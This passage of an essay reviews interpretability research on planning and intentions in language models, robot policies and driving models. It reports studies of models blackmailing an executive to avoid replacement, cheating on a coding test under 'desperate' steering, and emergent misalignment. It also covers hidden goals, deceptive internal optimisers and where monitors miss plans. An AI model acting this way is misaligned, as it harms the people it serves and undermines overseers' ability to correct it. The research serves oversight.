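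*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Haiku had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Further training to follow instructions refined its planning but didn't create it. Maar and colleagues also found planning in models trained only by imitation, with stronger effects after training to follow instructions.

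Hanna and Ameisen suggest why imitation might teach planning slowly. When a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training penalizes that one prediction and then supplies the correct "an" from the recorded text, so the model never has to finish a sentence containing its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which may create more pressure to plan.

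*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which covers four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, reports the most demanding test of the line break itself. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break made the next line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't redirect the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". Jacopin then took pairs of poems that differed only in the word before the line break, and copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance.

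Jacopin argues that this limits where Anthropic's finding applies, not that the finding is wrong, and the results of Maar and colleagues support that reading. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Jacopin's copying left the last word untouched, so Gemma 2 2B could still have taken its rhyme from there.

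### What a monitor could catch

Lindsey and colleagues traced the plan backwards from "rabbit" after Claude had produced it. An overseer wants to read the plan before the word appears, and the NLA comes closer to allowing this because it describes the line break without needing the finished line. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that planning features seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning to use it. The "rabbit" feature might be active only because the first line mentions a carrot. A person could also guess "rabbit" from that line, so the couplet is a weak test of whether reading activations reveals more than reading the prompt. Function vectors are limited because an overseer has to build one from examples of a task before looking for it, and so has to know which tasks to worry about.

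The evidence that these states drive behaviour is much stronger. When researchers changed the Haiku model's plan before it wrote a line, the line usually ended the way they had chosen. Function vectores also make a model give the right kind of answer when its prompt is only a single word.

The rhyme plan also persists, unlike anything in the chess or maze experiments. Haiku's planning features are active only at the line break, and steering at other tokens has no effect, so the model apparently forms the plan once and uses it later. Maar and colleagues found attention heads in Gemma2 9B that retrieve a plan this way. Two of them attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, and in four couplets, changing those two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. But the same heads contribute little when the model answers questions, so a monitor built around them could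 miss other kinds of plan. Function vectors carry over better, at least between prompts that call for the same simple task.

A reading that shows no plan would be hard to interpret. The transcoder found plans in about half of Haiku's couplets, and Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether it missed plans in the rest or Haiku made none. Looking in the wrong place could also mislead an overseer. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations at the line break differ according to the word before it, but Jacopin found that the difference has no detectable effect on the rhyme. A monitor at the line break could therefore report a rhyme that the model doesn't take from there, or show nothing when a plan is stored one token earlier.

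## Robots trained on human demonstrations

Researchers could recognise Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" because the plan was a word. A robot's output is a list of numbers that control its arm and gripper, and no single number corresponds to a plan to put a can in a basket. This makes it harder to find out what a robot is trying to do, even though its mistakes can break things or hurt people.

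### How a robot policy turns words into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of experts operating robots.

OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, outputs robot movements as language-model tokens. It was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Each command consists of seven numbers, which set the gripper's motion and whether it opens or closes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports that the developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin to one of the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's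 vocabulary. The model learns to predict these tokens with the standard language-model loss. At each step it receives one camera image and the instruction, with no record of earlier steps.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second, smaller network called the action expert. This network draws on the vision-language model's activations and produces 50 successive movements at once. It learns by flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out. Training mixes a recorded movement, a, with random noise, ε, and the network learns to output the difference between them:

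mixture = (1 − t)ε + ta

L = E‖v(mixture, t, o) − (a − ε)‖²

Here v is the network's output, t is a random number between 0 and 1, and o is the information from the vision-language model. Suppose one number in the recorded movement is 4 and the noise is 1. At t = 0.5 the network receives 2.5 and should output 3. To move the robot, the action expert starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten small steps.

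*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods developed for language models work less well on robots. Researchers can often name a language model's feature by looking at the words it promotes or the texts that activate it, but a feature that shifts a gripper slightly has no such label. Testing a feature also takes a lot of work, because a small change in movement may be noise, and only running the whole task shows whether it mattered.

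### One task's activations in another task's scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) begin *Not All Features Are Created Equal* with a policy that puts alphabet soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy dropped the soup on the floor. They don't say how many times they tried this, but the result raises their main question of whether the policy is aiming for the basket or repeating a movement towards where the basket used to be.

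Researchers recorded the activations of π0.5, a robot policy, while it successfully carried out one task, A, in simulation. They then gave it a different task, B, in B's scene, and at every step replaced the activations in the last two layers of its action expert, the part that generates movements, with those recorded during A. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of its task would adapt its movements to the new scene, while one with a stored movement would retrace its path from A. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movements were closer to those it had made in A than to those it had made in B. It completed B in only 2.6% of episodes.

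Replacing the activations with random ones of the same size had no such effect. In 200 episodes, the movements resembled A's 45.5% of the time, which is about chance.

The 99.6% comes from comparing the direction of movement step by step. When Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's whole path in 338 episodes, it was closer to A's in 87.0% of them. They also shuffled the order of A's recorded activations, and 47 of 54 episodes still counted as A by the step-by-step measure, so that measure can't show that the robot carried out A from start to finish.

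Results for four other VLAs ranged from 52.1% for SmolVLA, a small model, to 99.8% for X-VLA. These figures leave out steps where the movement was about equally similar to A and B. Including them barely changes the result for π0.5, but X-VLA's falls to 52.8% or 39.5%, depending on the measure of movement.

Grant and colleagues also tested a physical UR10e arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts without interference. They then swapped activations between the tasks of putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

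| Activations put into the action expert | Robot stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Robot moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| From the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that failed to move the toy, the arm had reached for it first but couldn't grip it.

Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position. It usually closed its gripper on empty air, and when two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

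### A goal or a stored movement

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. The 50 trials give little support for this, because the method almost guaranteed their result. The researchers overwrote the last two layers with values from a recording, so nothing in the new scene could affect the output. They report that the action expert reproduces the recorded action exactly if it also starts from the recorded noise, and they reused that noise on the physical arm. The arm was in effect replaying the recording, so it would have reached for the empty spot even if π0.5 had originally chosen the movement by locating the object.

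The maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B had a similar problem, since copying activations at every layer came close to copying the finished answer. The random activations rule out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the robot do A, but they don't show whether a goal or a stored movement produced A.

Policies that nobody has tampered with provide better evidence for stored movements. In a benchmark that moves objects from their usual positions, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one task, it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no detectable effect on where the gripper ended up. A policy aiming for the named object should have done better on all three tests.

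But without transplanted activations, the UR10e arm did reach for the displaced object when told to. It must have used the camera image to guide its reach rather than simply repeating a movement from training.

The best evidence for a goal comes from the vision-language part of the model. In scenes where several tasks were possible, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They calculated a single direction from the difference in activations between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler, then added it to the activations at the filler's positions. With this edit, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with a direction for another task. Similar edits worked on three of the other four vision-language-action models.

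This state is more like an intention than the transplanted movement is, because it selects a task and the rest of the network determines the movements. However, the researchers calculated and used each direction in the same scene, so they don't know whether it would work in a new one. They also cite work by Quanyi Li that gives evidence for both possibilities. Blending the text activations for two tasks made a related model, π0, chain them into a new task, but π0 also linked object names to where the objects had been in demonstrations.

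Most plausibly, π0.5 represents which of its learned tasks to do, then produces a movement that adjusts to the scene only within limits. A person who intends to put soup in a basket will aim for the basket wherever it is. To test whether π0.5 has that kind of goal, researchers could calculate the direction for "put the soup in the basket" with the basket in one place, then add it in a scene where the basket is somewhere else. If the arm went to the basket's new position, the state would represent more than a choice between familiar movements.

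### Whether the robot follows its instructions

Removing a robot's instruction tests whether the robot uses it to select the task. The results depend on the scene. In simulated scenes with several possible tasks, leaving the instruction blank reduced π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. In a set of tasks that mostly differ in which object to pick up, it reduced the rate from 91.0% to 31.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 96% of the time on that set without an instruction, apparently because it could infer the task from the scene. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

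Wulff and Cangelosi studied this in more detail in October 2026, using π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms ("apple" became "fruit"), reversing directions ("left" became "right"), naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. They then used activation patching, and an approximation of it that takes less compute, to see which layers of the action-producing network responded.

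Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and blank instructions, but not much to synonyms, more general words or the name of an absent object. Naming an absent object made the task impossible, but it had almost the same effect on GR00T as using a synonym. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that changing the object's name didn't change where π0.5 reached.

These results show that instructions influence the movements, but not that either model understands the instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the original demonstration and never ran the robot. If the instruction was changed from "left" to "right", a model that correctly went right would score badly because the demonstrator had gone left. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are also uncertain. The method that needs less compute agreed closely with full activation patching for GR00T (a correlation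 of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

### Making a robot move slowly or lift higher

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, labeled some of a VLA's neurons with words. Each of these neurons, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the network's activations. The researchers worked out which words that pattern would promote if the model were writing text, and picked out groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". They then held each group's activation at a set level while the robot moved.

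Researchers tested OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks. With the "fast" neurons switched on, the gripper moved 27.73% further on average than with the "slow" ones. The standardised effect ranged from about zero to 1.4, depending on how many neurons were activated and how strongly.

The researchers also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a physical UR5 arm, with ten runs per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, and both had more effect than adding a word to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unsteered movements, and the researchers measured the movements the steered model proposed.

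This shows that a concept learned from text can influence how a robot moves. But a movement's speed and height don't indicate its goal, since a robot can carry a toy slowly to the right place or the wrong one. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movements instead of words. Their method finds the points in a gripper's path where its motion changes, such as when it reaches an object or lets go, and groups similar points from repeated runs of the same task into events. It then looks for sparse-autoencoder features that switch on, switch off or spike at those events. To test whether these features affect the robot's behavior, they removed the top-ranked ones one at a time while the robot worked in simulation.

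| Success rate in simulation | No feature removed | Feature tied to an event | Feature most active overall | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events mattered more than those that were merely very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single highly ranked feature of either kind stopped the robot from working. This doesn't show that the feature is an intention, because the robot would also fail if it lost something it needs for every task. Jin and colleagues found that removing features chosen for one task did about as much damage to other tasks, which suggests that the features support movement in general.

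Weaker changes were more informative. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by 50% made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on one task, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on a second task. It succeeded in all 50 of these trials. However, the first feature came from a random sample, so finding it did not require the ranking by events.

Interventions can easily break a robot's behaviour. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8% at the last layer and to almost zero at three earlier layers. The reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variation in the activations, but small errors moved commands into the wrong bins and accumulated. The robot often stopped moving. The researchers limited the strength of their edits on a physical robot that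 approached coloured chips, because stronger edits could cause large, dangerous movements.

### Where a driving model expects to be

A car's future position is easier to label than a robot's grasp, so it is a convenient target for a probe. In *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained models to imitate human driving, using between 100 and 10,000 recorded scenes. They then trained linear probes to predict which of 64 grid squares the car would be in one to four seconds later.

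The probes predicted the right square at least 40% of the time, even four seconds ahead. But a car's speed and direction already reveal a lot about where it is going, so the researchers also trained probes on the model's raw input. Probes trained on the model's activations predicted better than those trained on the input, though their advantage shrank as the researchers trained the model on more scenes. The researchers take the shrinking advantage as a sign that the model had finished learning to plan. It could equally mean that the model simply passes along much of the information the probes detect from its input.

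Predictions of where other vehicles would be were much worse, scoring below 20% on a measure that balances missed and false detections, but here the advantage over the raw input grew with more training data. The models' driving also improved with more data. On new scenes, collisions with other vehicles fell from 19.0% with 100 training scenes to 6.9% with 10,000, though the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal stopped improving at about 70% after 1,000.

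Jeon and colleagues didn't change any of the model's activations, so they can't say whether the model uses the position that the probe reads. The position also doesn't show why the car will be there. A car that will be stationary in two seconds might be stopping for a pedestrian or, like the car that had learned to brake whenever its own brake light was on, for something irrelevant.

### What an operator could monitor

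The most practical monitors for working robots today detect signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) found that π0-FAST's activations move into the same region when it is failing, regardless of the task, and trained a detector to recognise this. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when activations look unlike those from training, or when the robot's latest plan conflicts with its previous plan for the same stretch of movement. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's movements, because operators often can't access the activations of commercial models, and because activations mix the appearance of the scene with what the robot is doing.

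An operator can also check planned movements directly. π0.5 produces 50 at a time, which would cover just over three seconds at the 15 steps a second used to record the UR10e demonstrations. Without any theory of what the robot intends, an ordinary program could work out where those movements lead and stop the arm before it entered a space where someone was standing.

Grant and colleagues suggest two rules of thumb for diagnosing failures in models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert, and if it hesitates or never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the vision-language part. These rules are based on deliberately disrupting each part, so they may not hold for faults that arise naturally.

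None of these monitors reports the robot's goal. An arm that smoothly stacks the wrong blocks may stay within the permitted area and show no sign of failure. An operator can check for such mistakes before deployment by moving objects a few centimetres, swapping their positions and changing the instruction.

### The goal inside the robot

Overseers can easily read which instruction a vision-language-action model has received. Probes on the late layers of all five models that Grant and colleagues studied could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even when the instruction had little effect on behaviour. But the operator already knows the instruction, so it would be more useful to read which task the robot is actually carrying out. There is weaker evidence that overseers can do this. The researchers could tell four tasks apart in π0.5's action expert with 71.9% accuracy.

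That reading also failed a causal test. When the 20 numbers that best distinguished the tasks were replaced with those from another task, π0.5 usually carried on with its original task. Adding the direction in the vision-language model does make the robot do the chosen task, so an operator who wanted to monitor π0.5's choice of task would do better to look there.

There is little evidence that a vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps a goal from one step to the next. OpenVLA starts afresh from a single image at each step, and what it needs from its inputs may change during a task. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) replaced OpenVLA-OFT's camera images, arm position or instruction during different stages of 30 simulated tasks. In 25 of them, the input that mattered most changed between stages. π0.5 commits to a short sequence of movements at a time, but nobody has shown that it would keep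 to the same task from one sequence to the next if the instruction were removed.

Researchers can easily miss the state that selects the task. Jin and colleagues removed single features from π0.5's vision-language model and saw almost no change, but Grant and colleagues could choose the robot's task by adding one direction in the same part of the network. Grant and colleagues nearly missed that direction too, because they first searched layers 9 and 13, where nothing worked, and only later found it in layers 2 and 5.

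## Whose intentions a language model represents

People who demonstrate tasks for a robot are nearly always trying to follow the instruction, but the people who wrote a language model's training text were trying to inform, sell, console or mislead, and many of them wrote about characters with aims of their own. A model can better predict what a blackmailer in a thriller will say next if it represents what the blackmailer wants. So if an overseer finds something like "threaten him" in a model's activations, the intention might belong to a character in a story, to the user, or to the chatbot that is about to send an email. Karvonen's chess model had a milder version of this problem, because its estimate of skill described the players it was imitating.

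### Working back to the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that a model trained to predict text sometimes forms rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people mentioned in the text. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a writer's state of mind influences what the writer says. Andreas borrows Bratman's picture of agency, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions. Here the actions are words, and the model has to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions from them.

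Andreas tested whether a language model represents the kind of author behind a text, using a made-up encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements by one unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next statement in 10,000 such articles. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth statement then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

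That is close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O author has a 1 in 32 chance of picking five A statements in a row, so five A statements make an A author 32 times as likely as an O author. A reader who reasoned this way would be right about 97.9% of the time. Andreas also started the network from its average activations on articles by A authors. The network then wrote like an A author 89% of the time and like an O author otherwise.

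The evidence from real text is patchier. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which one of 4,096 activations predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing that activation at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another study, models answered questions that people often get wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. That study didn't examine activations, so it shows only that describing a writer's aims changes the answers.

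Andreas calls these results narrow slices of belief, desire and intention. The encyclopedia network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradict one another. It also starts writing without a fixed author. Each statement it happens to produce narrows the range of possible authors, and later statements have to fit those that remain. Williams found this weak commitment in language models.

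### The Assistant as a character

A chatbot is a language model that continues a transcript. Software formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this character is the right thing to study. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them.

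The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats every training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Each example shifts weight toward the hypotheses about that character that predicted it. On this view, one can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do, given the traits that training has made likely.

Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", a natural slip if the model bases the Assistant on human writers. In a test of Claude Opus 4, researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued the text with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded such a goal.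 An overseer who took the reasoning literally would have reported a hidden goal, but the model was more likely continuing a familiar kind of story.

Features inside the models also provide evidence. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the Assistant withholds something it knows and in stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. Injecting features for secrecy or sarcasm into an earlier Claude model made the Assistant secretive or sarcastic, and those features also respond to the same traits in people in ordinary text.

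Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory explains. They allow that the Assistant character may vary between conversations, and that the model may drop the character or play it badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model playing the character badly. But the theory allows so many exceptions that it is hard to say what would count against it. They also warn that current tools may be best at finding representations left over from pre-training, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

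### Bad code and bad character

The most striking evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model started praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

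A calculation with invented numbers shows how the persona selection model would explain this. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 98% chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 2% chance that it is a malicious one. A careful programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1 program out of 100, and a malicious one in 50 out of 100. After one example of insecure code,

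P(malicious) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

After a second example, the figure is about 0.98. A malicious person also has views about dictators and crime, so the change affects the model's answers on those subjects too. But if a teacher had asked for the insecure code, a careful programmer would also have supplied it, so the examples would hardly have changed the probabilities.

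Researchers have found internal features that fit this explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, an OpenAI team found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such fine-tuning. Steering the model with this feature strengthened or weakened the misalignment, and in pre-training text the feature activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction nearly restored normal behavior in misaligned models. When they searched a million web documents for the features' origins, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

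A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that prompts, examples and fine-tuning move a model along these vectors, and that steering along them produces the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that Chen's team also proposed measuring training data against the vectors so that developers could spot suspicious data before using it.

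Nadaf tested whether a persona of this kind is necessary for emergent misalignment, using one open model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, so the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf collected these differences into a small set of directions and deleted those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad examples produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

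These results make it very likely that the persona directions carry the misalignment, but they are weaker evidence about why it spreads. Deleting the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread. In Nadaf's own runs, insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while the version framed as teaching material produced 4.5% to 8.0%. If the model were treating the code as evidence of bad character, the version without that framing should have produced more misaligned answers. In this model, misalignment may instead spread because fine-tuning affects directions that happen to influence many behaviours at once.

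Either way, these directions describe a character's traits but not its plans. An overseer who saw a reading of "malicious" would learn that the model is writing a malicious character, but not what that character is about to do.

### The same state in different characters

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, directly tested whether the Assistant and story characters share internal states. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. They used the model's activations on these stories to compute a steering vector for each emotion, so the vectors came entirely from fictional characters.

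The researchers then steered the Assistant with these vectors. In one scenario, an AI email assistant called Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In another, the model has to write code that passes a test with an impossible time limit and can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases.

| Steering | Blackmails Kyle | Cheats on the coding test |
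|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. Pushing the activations by only 5% of their usual length, in a direction derived from stories about other people, still greatly changed what the Assistant did. When the researchers made the model more "desperate" on the coding task, it cheated, but its writing showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

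But the vector doesn't show who is desperate. In one blackmail transcript, its activation rose sharply when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private, and was high again when the model reasoned its way to blackmail. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first peak would have detected Kyle's desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other speaker, but neither was specific to the Assistant. Both looked much the same in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2".

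*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found more separation in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The study compared the features active when the model answered as the Assistant, played a role such as a janitor or a dog, and wrote a story. Features that brought out the Assistant's typical behaviour stayed partly active during role-play. At the two deeper layers examined, none of these features belonged to the stories.

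There were at most eight such features in any layer. The method also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, so it would have discarded a "desperate" feature used equally for all characters. The two studies therefore don't conflict. A model could use one set of emotion features for every character and a few other features to mark that the Assistant is speaking. If that is also true of larger models, a monitor could read both to distinguish the Assistant's emotions from another character's.

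Traits can pass from one character to another, so keeping the characters apart may not be enough. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser was insulted and responded with subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

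Characters who resembled the Assistant influenced its behavior the most. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed.

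This is hard to explain with the persona selection model, because a story about a human adviser is not evidence about what the Assistant is like, and no familiar kind of person talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the model learned to respond in a certain way whenever its internal state resembled the one in the stories. The implication for overseers is that an aim the model represents as a fictional character's during training can later become the Assistant's.

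### Something behind the characters

If the Assistant is a character, something must produce it, and Marks and colleagues describe several views of what that is. At one extreme, the language model is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, with goals of its own that could override the character. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to select whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if no persona has that aim.

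Models usually don't show coherent goals when they aren't playing the Assistant, although the mask view predicts that they would. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

A coin-flip test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that the Assistant would do a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads, and plan how to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task the Assistant prefers. Before post-training, the same model was close to 50–50.

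The Assistant wasn't speaking in that message, so its preferences had affected text outside its own turns. The model might have preferences that match the Assistant's, it might have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does rule out the idea that a post-trained model is a neutral predictor of text.

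Role-play shows a similar pull toward the model's defaults. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed six models in 40 story worlds and compared each character's choices with what the model would have done without the role, at 3,846 points. In three cases out of four, the model's default was acceptable for the character. Where it was not, the default was more cautious than the character's choice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that prompting a model to speak as a historical figure largely did not change its internal representation of what is true. More thorough character training began to shift that representation, most clearly in the larger model. Something stable therefore remains beneath an assigned role, but it could simply be the Assistant.

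Marks and colleagues think that training will usually reuse personas, because a model that can already simulate people with goals needs few changes to simulate a helpful person. They also note that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning become very good at chess without any human examples. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without a persona, and more reinforcement learning could make this more common.

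### Whether good prediction requires a goal

Some AI safety researchers have argued that imitation alone could produce an agent with dangerous goals. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate six such arguments and reply to each. They argue that a network that took total control over humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would let everyone die. Training, they argue, pushes networks towards good imitations.

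One opposing argument, drawn from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting well requires thinking. A very good predictor has to decide what to attend to and what to work out, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world's resources, so a capable enough predictor would see this and take control.

The first step of this argument is sound, since even VPT's attention heads are selective. But training can shape where a network attends without making it represent accuracy as a goal. Cohen and Hutter object instead that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the predictor would have no reason to believe its choices affect the world.

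They argue that any planner needs a model of what its actions lead to, and that two models fit everything this planner has experienced. In the simpler one, a choice about attention affects the rest of the computation, which affects the accuracy of the prediction, and nothing after that matters. In the more complicated one, the same choice changes a physical computer, which changes events on Earth. Because both fit, the planner should adopt the simpler one. Knowing a great deal about Earth wouldn't be enough to form the more complicated model, because the planner would also have to work out what would happen if it made choices it never made.

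This argument is convincing for imitation training, because the network never receives input that its own output has changed. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, or for a model in use, whose words affect what a user writes back. It also assumes that networks tend to learn the explanation that looks simpler to us, and Cohen and Hutter don't test that experimentally.

Yudkowsky has also argued that a network that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan, and that using this ability would reveal the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter accept that the network would contain this ability, but reply that a planning routine needs a goal and a list of possible actions as inputs, and only outputs a plan. A network predicting a novel might work out how a character would rob a bank, but it would use the plan only to predict the novel's text. They add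 that predicting people requires human planning, which is good but a bit lazy, rather than planning that uses every available resource.

This reply works for a novel, but an AI agent has software that carries out what the Assistant writes. If the character plans to blackmail Kyle, the software sends the email. The danger then comes from the character's plan, not from a hidden planner, and the plan can do harm even if it is no better than a human's.

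The last argument concerns a learned internal optimiser, a part of the network that plans towards its own goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who said only that this might happen. In the adapted version, the optimiser works out that it is inside a network in training. It lets the network imitate people well so that training won't change the optimiser, and pursues its own goal after release.

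Cohen and Hutter first object that nothing in imitation training would teach the optimiser that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network. A planner that helps with one prediction does not need beliefs about next month. This is a good reason to doubt that a planner with such beliefs would arise, but it is weaker for a model whose training text describes how developers train and release language models.

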